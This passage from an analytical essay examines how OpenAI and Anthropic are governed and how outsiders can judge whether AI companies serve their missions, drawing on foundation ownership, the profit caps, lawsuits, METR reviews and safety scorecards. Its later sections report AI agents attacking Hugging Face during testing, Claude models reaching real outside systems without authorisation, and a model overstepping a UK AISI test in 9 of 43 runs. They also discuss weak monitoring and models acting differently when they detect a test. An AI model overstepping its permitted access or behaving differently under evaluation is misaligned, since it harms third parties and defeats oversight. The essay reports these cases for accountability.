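These companies do well commercially. Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose, in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), found that listed Danish companies with foundation owners performed at least as well as others. Thomsen and colleagues reported in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that such companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. This may be partly because founders tend to leave foundations companies that are already successful. Still, the Danish record is good evidence that a business can do well without owners who want to get rich.

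The studies measured profit and survival, so they are much weaker evidence that foundations protect the public. Selling more insulin usually helps both Novo Nordisk's finances and its patients, so its foundation rarely has to choose between them. The foundation did overrule the company's board in October 2025, but it wanted faster change after the company had lost market share in weight-loss drugs. The company's chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over.

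In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Hansmann and Thomsen also compared more than 100 Danish foundation-owned companies with one another. The companies were more profitable when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. They suggest that a detached board behaves more like a real owner, whereas insiders on a board are supervising themselves. The board of OpenAI's charity has very little separation from the company's management.

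### The profit cap

When OpenAI's charity took on its first investors in 2019, it capped their earnings at 100 times what they invested. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake grew to $5 billion, the other $4 billion would go to the charity.

The cap was meant for a future in which OpenAI became more successful than any company in history. In a 2019 passage quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI might create "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company", and that all but a fraction of it would then return to the world. Until then, the cap did little to restrain anyone. An investor whose $10 million had grown to $500 million would still have gained as much from each further dollar of profit as in an ordinary company.

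Before the cap took effect, the public depended on the charity's control of the company. The charity's directors could dismiss the chief executive and had no duty to make money for investors.

### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023, four of the charity's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave almost no details publicly. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision just before the public did. It soon offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Many of them also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

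Altman was back within days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. No court had reversed their decision, and no stockholder had the right to. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to make decisions from effective control over them. In the paper's model, people with the formal right often defer to subordinates who know more, but OpenAI's directors gave way mainly because their subordinates could leave.

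This helps explain why OpenAI's charity couldn't replace its company's chief executive, even though the Novo Nordisk Foundation could replace a whole board. Novo Nordisk's staff can't take its factories and patents with them when they resign. OpenAI depended heavily on its researchers, and Microsoft already had a licence to its technology and owned the computers it ran on. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could be true if the company had become dangerous, but if nearly everyone had moved to Microsoft, they would have carried on the same work without a charity in control.

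The crisis is weaker evidence about safety decisions than people often assume. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. The directors also never gave the staff an explanation that might have won them over. If a board stopped one dangerous model and published its reasons, many employees might support it, especially after the resignations of 2026, but the board would still need a good share of the staff to stay.

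### The plan to remove the charity from control

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control of the company. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the charity would become a minority stockholder that funded projects in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024 after hearing that OpenAI planned to restructure. Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the charity would stay in control, and in October 2025 the two officials agreed not to object to a revised version.

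This table draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of legal advocates and a former employee who had campaigned against the change:

| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The charity | The company's own board | The company's board, but the charity appoints its members and can halt releases |
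| If profit and mission conflict | The mission comes first | Directors balance the two, at best | Only the mission counts on safety and security, and directors balance the two elsewhere |
| Charity's financial share | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, without the caps | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant but without the caps |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the charity | No special right | No special right |
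| Supervision by attorneys general | Over the charity, and through it the business | Almost none over the business | Over the charity's powers and OpenAI's promises to the states |

The coalition judged the outcome much better than the first proposal but worse than the structure it replaced. It especially regretted that the charity lost its right to govern AGI, because OpenAI had set up the for-profit arm to pay for that work.

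### Safety decisions without regard to profit

The most unusual promise is that the company's directors must consider "only the Mission" in safety and security matters and may not consider stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI made this promise in its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). Unlike the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, its directors may not count the imagined model's $10 billion profit in favour of releasing it.

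However, directors can still consider money if they think it serves the mission. A director who believes that humanity is safer with OpenAI in the lead could argue that the company needs the $10 billion to stay there. He would be considering only the mission, as the rule requires, but would reach the same decision as a director who cared only about profit. The rule also covers only safety and security, so the coalition worries about other decisions, such as lobbying, where the mission and the business may conflict just as badly.

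The charity has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model has passed the company's own tests. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. He cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and must receive all the information its directors regularly get.

This gives the committee a more direct power than Anthropic's trustees have. If the trustees wanted to withdraw a dangerous model, they would need a fourth vote on the company's board. Kolter's committee can block a release without a board vote, but it has to choose to do so. Stokel-Walker explains that Altman, or someone he designates, ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group. The charity's board could presumably replace committee members it found too cautious, and most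 of that board's members help run the company.

The charity alone appoints the company's directors, but Not For Private Gain reports that the company's charter also lets stockholders remove them by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If the charity voted its 26% against a removal, the investors would need about 90% of all the other shares. That would be very hard, though it gets easier if the charity's share shrinks as the company issues more stock.

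OpenAI also promised that the company would follow its 2018 charter. Under the charter, if a rival that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously is about to reach AGI first, OpenAI must give up the race and help the rival instead. A company that did this would give up an enormous amount of money. But the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding, and OpenAI can decide for itself whether a rival deserves its help.

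Bonta can enforce much of the rest by taking disputes over the agreement to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without California's consent. OpenAI must give him 21 days' notice before the charity consents to a sale of control, a change in the company's mission or the loss of its own right to appoint directors. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission every year. Anthropic made no comparable agreement with a state official when it set up its trust, so OpenAI's structure is clearly stronger on enforcement.

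### What the charity received for the caps

OpenAI has not published the details of the old caps, so outsiders cannot say exactly what they were worth. An example with invented caps helps show what changed. If investors and staff could take at most $1 trillion between them, the charity would have received 2% until they reached that limit and everything after that.

| Total value of the company | Charity's share with the caps | Charity's share at 26% |
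|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion, plus the warrant |

The charity does much better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is merely one of the world's largest companies, but much worse if it grows far larger than any company ever has. The founders designed the caps for the second case.

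The warrant makes up some of the difference. It gives the charity more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many. Obsolete cites a report that these shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company were worth $5 trillion. In the example, the charity would still have far less than the caps would have given it.

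Altman defended the change by arguing that caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition should hold profits down, perhaps so far that investors would never have reached the caps. Obsolete replies that investors would then have had little reason to want the caps removed. Investors might have preferred ordinary shares, and OpenAI told California that many potential investors had stayed away because of its nonprofit structure. But Luigi Zingales, Hart's co-author on stockholders' welfare, argued that a cap of 100 times investment hardly limited OpenAI's ability to raise money. Mowshowitz has called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. That is too strong a claim when we don't know the terms of the caps and the warrant, though OpenAI could easily answer it by publishing them.

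The new stake also changes the charity's incentives, because it can now spend far more on good causes if the company's shares rise, and it gets an additional reward if they rise tenfold before a deadline. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards speed. Directors may not keep the money, so they should be less tempted than an owner would be. But a director who wants to cure diseases might sincerely think that a slightly riskier release would save more lives by funding research. The OpenAI Foundation lists the life sciences among its first grant programmes and has committed $25 billion to health and to technical work on AI resilience (ways to limit AI's risks).

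### The first year of the agreement

Eleven people sit on the charity's board, and nine of them are also directors of the company. The charity's power to replace the company's directors is therefore largely held by those directors themselves. Two of the nine, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, are bank chiefs who joined both boards in July 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects their appointments with the planned share sale.

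California accepted this overlap and asked for only limited protections. The company must train the shared directors every year in the separate duties they owe to each organisation. The charity also had to have a second director who was not also on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the final settlement protects the charity better than earlier proposals did, but that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Research by Hansmann and Thomsen gives her concern some support, although they measured how well foundations supervised a company's profits rather than its safety.

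OpenAI gave the extra seat to Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The agreement didn't require an expert on AI safety, so OpenAI chose a more demanding overseer than it had to. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He thought that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

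The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by campaigners critical of the company, gave OpenAI poor marks for the year. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The report card is wrong that the agreement requires the charity to staff and resource its safety committee properly. The agreement instead requires the company to provide, without charge, staff and other resources that the charity reasonably requests. A few part-time directors can't supervise a company of this size on their own, so it matters a good deal whether they request this help.

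The campaigners' evidence on conflicts of interest is stronger. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners. None of this shows that OpenAI paid too much or chose badly, but a charity's rule against paying profits to insiders loses some of its value if those insiders can benefit through other companies. The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who counts as independent.

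The safety committee also needs information from people inside the company. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, appealed to the committee directly. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking to the press and wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. This is only their side of the dispute, but a part-time committee would struggle to learn of a danger that employees were afraid to mention.

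They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators access similar to employees'. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced a pilot with the outside groups Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than the access Altman had described. The pilot still goes beyond what the agreement with California required.

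Bonta sued both the charity and the company the same day, over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of obstructing his investigation. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled out one company over a problem every major AI developer had identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

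Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to companies that no charity controls. The attack began during testing, before any release, so the safety committee's best-known power, to halt a release, was of no use. The committee still had a responsibility here, because its duties include overseeing how OpenAI develops its models.

### *Musk v. Altman*

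Elon Musk sued, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. He argued that his gifts and his discussions with Altman and Brockman when they founded OpenAI had created a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use the money for a particular public purpose. He claimed they had broken that trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning the charity into a largely commercial enterprise, and that Microsoft had helped them. He wanted $150 billion to go to charity, the for-profit structure undone and Altman removed from the board.

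OpenAI had good reasons to question Musk's motives. He owned a competitor, xAI, and had once proposed taking control of OpenAI himself. But he could still be right that OpenAI broke a promise, and his lawsuit made public much of the evidence about Altman's investments.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact on substantial evidence.

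Because Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, much depended on whether he should have known enough to sue before August 2021. By then the for-profit arm and Microsoft's investment in it had been public for about two years. Time limits are useful because memories fade and people need to be able to rely on arrangements that nobody has challenged, but they work badly against mission drift. A donor may have little to complain about after the first small change, and may be too late to sue once the change is obvious.

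The jury therefore never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, or whether Altman and Brockman had broken one. Even a verdict on those points would have left out a large part of OpenAI's mission, because the judge had ruled existential risk outside the scope of the trial. She and the jury were deciding what the founders owed Musk and the charity, so they did not need to ask whether OpenAI had made powerful AI safer.

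The attorneys general did not settle the question either. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's Bonta said the concessions he had secured would ensure that OpenAI used "charitable assets" for their intended purpose. But he and Jennings only agreed not to object to the restructuring, which is a weaker judgement than finding that it served humanity better than the old structure. Bonta also relied on what OpenAI had told him and reserved all his rights, so he could still go to court if he concluded the charity had neglected its mission.

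## How to tell whether a company is serving its mission

If Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, ever took OpenAI's charity to court for neglecting its mission, he would have to explain what success should have looked like. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to prevent a catastrophe, but if none happens, it will be hard to tell whether they prevented it. In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that couldn't handle dates after 1999. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about whether the repairs worked or the danger had always been small. Countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. Nobody can make a similar comparison for human extinction, because there is only one world to observe.

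A company's effect also depends on what its rivals would have done without it. In his November essay, Amodei writes that he and his co-founders hoped to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. This is the right standard for such a mission, but applying it means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the company, which no one can observe.

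### From safety budgets to effects on the world

Most of the available evidence is about something easier to observe than a company's effect on the world:

| Measure | What it counts | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What the company spends on safety | 200 safety researchers | They may achieve nothing |
| Outputs | What the spending produces | A filter that blocks requests for help with attacks | It may work only in tests |
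| Outcomes | What happens when people use the company's models | Fewer customers get such help | The company may miss some failures |
| Counterfactual impact | The difference the company makes to the world | Fewer attacks than if the company didn't exist | Nobody can observe it directly |

Suppose 100 people a year ask a company's model to help them attack someone, and its filter blocks 95 of them. If 60 of those 95 then get the same help from a rival's model, the filter has kept only 35 people from getting it. If the rival later copies the filter, the first company deserves some credit for the people the copy stops. But the first company also deserves some blame if its success led the rival to rush out its model. The company's own records would show 95 blocked requests in every case.

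Inputs, such as safety staff and computing power, are the easiest evidence to count but the least informative. A company that doubles its safety staff from 100 to 200 while growing from 1,000 employees to 4,000 has halved the share of its people who work on safety. It can also label work as safety that customers would pay for even if nobody worried about extinction, such as stopping a model from inventing facts. OpenAI's promise to give its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power was unusually precise, but the public had to learn from journalists that the team apparently never got it.

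Amodei expects much of Anthropic's impact to come through its rivals, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

Safety policies are a rough test of this theory. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published policies of their own, though governments were also asking for them. By mid-2026, all four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. So companies may copy each other's retreats as well as their improvements. Amodei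 also admits that being ahead makes Anthropic's example more powerful but speeds up the whole field.

### What a sacrifice reveals

Because impact is hard to measure, observers often ask whether a company will give up money for its mission. Economists call such a sacrifice a *costly signal* if it shows commitment because it would not be worthwhile for someone less committed. Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as an example. A difficult degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if she learned nothing useful, as long as less able people would find the degree too hard to be worth getting.

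Suppose 100 AI companies put their mission first and 100 put profit first. A company picked at random is equally likely to be either. Each company can then make a sacrifice for safety. If 60 mission-led companies and 30 profit-led ones make it, 60 of those 90 companies are mission-led, or 67%. If the sacrifice is so expensive that only five profit-led companies make it, but 60 mission-led ones still do, the share rises to 60 of 65, or 92%.

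The general rule is to multiply the odds that a company is mission-led by how many times more likely a mission-led company is to make the sacrifice than one that cares only about profit. If it is twice as likely, even odds become 2 to 1, and if it is 12 times as likely, they become 12 to 1. The size of the sacrifice therefore matters less than whether a company that cared only about profit would have made it too.

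Refusing to make a sacrifice is also informative. In the expensive case, 40 mission-led companies and 95 profit-led ones refuse, so a company that refuses has a 30% chance of being mission-led. Companies announce the sacrifices they make but seldom the ones they decide against, which can badly mislead an observer. Suppose a company has had ten separate chances to make the cheaper sacrifice and has taken two. An observer who hears only about those two will put the chance that the company is mission-led at 80%, but would put it at about 4% if she also knew about the eight refusals.

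Even a perfect signal would reveal only what a company's leaders want. The leaders of Birch, the imagined developer, were sincere, but the company still made the world more dangerous, so observers also have to judge any real sacrifice by its effect.

### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

By November 2024 Anthropic was making Claude available to the US government through Palantir, a data company that works closely with the military. In early 2026 the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it kept to this after the department threatened to cancel its contracts.

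Anthropic lost a contract worth about $200 million, roughly 4% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The "supply-chain risk" label was potentially much more expensive, because it could force companies that sell to the military to stop using Claude for that work. An investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr. also dropped plans to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic. A district court sided with Anthropic in August. Nolan reports that the court found the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. Anthropic lost on appeal in September and then asked the full court to rehear the case. By then the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

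A sacrifice is evidence of a company's motives because of what its leaders expected to lose. In February, Anthropic's leaders couldn't have known how customers or judges would react to their refusal, so it still counts as evidence even though the company's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the dispute.

A profit-led company might have refused too. The refusal may have helped Anthropic keep staff who would have hated to work on such weapons, and reassured foreign customers who worry about American surveillance. But OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the department, reportedly without the constraints Anthropic had wanted, which suggests the offer was still commercially attractive. That doesn't prove OpenAI was putting profit first, because its leaders could sincerely believe that an elected government, rather than a company, should decide how its military uses AI.

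Suppose 60% of mission-led companies and 15% of profit-led ones would have refused under that much pressure. If we thought Anthropic was equally likely to be either kind, its refusal raises the chance that it is mission-led from 50% to 80%. The 60% and 15% are guesses, but the refusal is among the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders will risk money for a principle.

The effect on the world was probably smaller, because the military could buy from other companies. Anthropic's limits also still allowed many other uses. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the company for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed about 120 children. When a journalist asked Amodei about Claude's possible role, he said he didn't know how the military had used it. He added that the use wouldn't have crossed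 the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic's refusal therefore shows that the company will accept losses to keep two particular limits. It provides little evidence of how well the company prevents other harm from military AI, and even less of whether it can control its own models.

### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Companies and democratic governments would together control the speed of AI development. The United States would seek a safety agreement with China while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips. The November sequel added proposals for a law, including a 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a much more capable model to improve its successors.

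Anthropic adopted some of these ideas on its own. It delayed training its next model from November to January, stopped the general release of new frontier models, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new one for research on making AI more capable. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls the training delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models.

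It is hard to estimate how much the training delay cost Anthropic. The company had recently needed to rent extra computing power at short notice, so it could probably use the computers freed by the delay to serve customers. Its share price reached a record three days after the announcement, which suggests that investors weren't very alarmed, although many other things affect the price. Anthropic has commercial reasons to want better security, since a thief who stole its model could sell the same product. If 40% of profit-led companies would have accepted such a delay, the delay raises the probability that Anthropic is serving its mission from 50% to only 60%.

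The delay's effect on the race also looks small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A six-week delay can have so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

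The shorter waiting period may matter more. Lifland's model predicts that if Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. The proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these forecasts are very uncertain, and they measure only how long automation is postponed. If Anthropic used the six weeks to fix a serious weakness, the delay was worth more than the two or three days of postponement. Outside evaluators could check in January whether it did.

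Lifland doesn't think any of this is enough. He expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants companies to stop AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A reader could believe Amodei is sincere and still agree with Lifland that Anthropic is doing far too little.

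The longer Anthropic pauses general releases, the more revenue it loses, because customers can buy a rival's newer model. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to be careful. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds, within days of the model's release. Holding a model back voluntarily may be less disruptive than withdrawing one that customers already rely on. The pause should reduce the harm customers can do with new models, but it does much less to prevent a model from escaping Anthropic's control, because the company can still use new models internally.

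In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, a reader points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safe. This could be a larger sacrifice than the training delay, because a company can spare weeks more easily than good researchers. To judge it, outsiders would need to know how many people moved and how long they stayed in their new jobs.

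### Comparable decisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Some decisions that look like sacrifices weren't voluntary. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI at first let only selected partners use its GPT-5.6 model. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #77* that it did so at the request of the US government, which wanted to assess what the model could do. A profit-led company would probably have complied too, so the limited release gives almost no evidence about OpenAI's motives.

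On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second *Pacing the Frontier* essay, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses the two proposals together. OpenAI's proposal requires nothing of the company until others agree, so for now it is weak evidence that OpenAI is serving its mission. The Future of Life Institute made the same criticism of earlier statements from all three leading companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said he would support one. But they all wanted well-funded competitors in several countries to stop at the same time, under terms that everyone could verify, and none of them promised to go first.

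OpenAI has made some choices that were harder to fake. It put Paul Christiano, who thinks the industry is on course for unacceptable risks, on its safety committee, and it has begun letting in outside evaluators. Neither cost much money, but both gave well-informed people the ability to embarrass the company. The value of these choices as evidence will depend on what OpenAI does when one of those people objects to something profitable.

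Google DeepMind's best-known gift to the public is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Since 2022 the company has let anyone look up its predictions for more than 200 million proteins for free. It gave up possible licence fees but gained an excellent reputation among scientists, and its parent company, Alphabet, also owns a business that uses the technology to design drugs. AlphaFold has clearly helped biologists, which is good evidence that DeepMind serves the public in some ways, but it is no evidence of how the company would handle a dangerous model. If DeepMind gave up money for the sake of safety, that might also be harder to notice, because the amount would be a tiny part of Alphabet's results.

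### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic regularly publishes its own estimate of the danger from its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from a misaligned one. METR, the organisation that Joe Benton joined after leaving Anthropic's safety team, has reviewed parts of these reports three times in 2026:

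| METR's review | What METR could see | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May: could AI automate research dangerously? | Anthropic's February report and some non-public material | Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low |
| October: could a misaligned model cause a catastrophe? | Only Anthropic's internal August report | The risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
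| November: could AI automate research dangerously? | A private version of the August report and extensive other data | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed any part of it, but did neither. The three reviewers agreed with Anthropic's overall risk estimate, but called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

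Why they agree matters more than the agreement. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a careless company could have built an equally safe one. The October review is therefore somewhat reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's precautions work, and it will become less reassuring as the models become more capable.

For the November review, METR had far more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. It also says evaluators need to be independent, meaning they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money. But Anthropic could still remove non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most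 of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had cut evidence behind them.

That assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models had already reached the warning threshold in July. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though it said it was relying on its expectations for future models. This shows why evaluators who can publish a disagreement are valuable, though it doesn't prove that METR changed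 Anthropic's mind.

Anthropic's own reports also contain some unflattering information. According to a cybersecurity blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised that Anthropic revealed so much that it didn't have to. Anthropic was about to sell shares and had good reason to keep quiet about such things, so the disclosures count in its favour. As Mowshowitz acknowledges, this assumes that Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst.

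### Scorecards and voluntary promises

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, it collected public documents and companies' answers to a survey up to 3 June. Seven experts then graded nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. These are the results for four of them:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
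| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | F |

Anthropic did best overall and had its widest lead in governance, but it got the same poor grade as OpenAI for existential safety, the area that matters most to both companies' missions. The experts considered the whole industry's efforts there "entirely inadequate".

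The index mostly measures outputs, such as published policies and tests. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. None of the index's indicators measures how much a company speeds up the race, so a company could earn a good grade while making everyone less safe. The institute also takes sides in the debate. In 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until experts agree it is safe, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed that statement. A company that disagrees with the statement could still be careful.

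Other researchers have checked whether companies keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the public behaviour of 16 companies against a detailed list of the safety commitments they had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about 50%. On protecting their models from theft, the companies averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

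Those zeros don't necessarily mean that the companies had no security, since a company that protected its models well but kept the details secret would also score badly. A company can also score too well if it weakens a promise. If it promises to pause, then deletes the promise and carries on, a researcher who checks only its current policy will find that it has kept its word. A fair study has to compare the company's conduct with every version of its policy.

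### Incidents and investigations

Both companies disclosed serious failures in 2026. The best known is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI later reported other cases and had published 19 by 16 October, according to *Fortune*.

Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems four times during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the Claude Mythos 5 model with internet access and without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

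Ranking the companies by how many incidents they report would be a mistake. If one company has ten incidents and finds eight, while another has 30 and finds three, the second looks safer because it searched less carefully. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. It discovered a fourth while preparing more records for METR, then searched about 481 million records without finding another as serious. The larger search makes the count of four more convincing, though Anthropic did the search itself.

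The British result is more useful than a simple count because we know how many runs there were. If the institute repeated the same test on every company's models, it could compare them fairly and see whether they were improving, although a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

Officials have started to seek evidence themselves. California investigated the Hugging Face attack before suing OpenAI. In September, METR's president discussed patterns across the industry at a Senate subcommittee hearing on dangerous AI agents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*. An investigation isn't proof of wrongdoing,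 but officials can compel a company to hand over records that it wouldn't show an evaluator voluntarily.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

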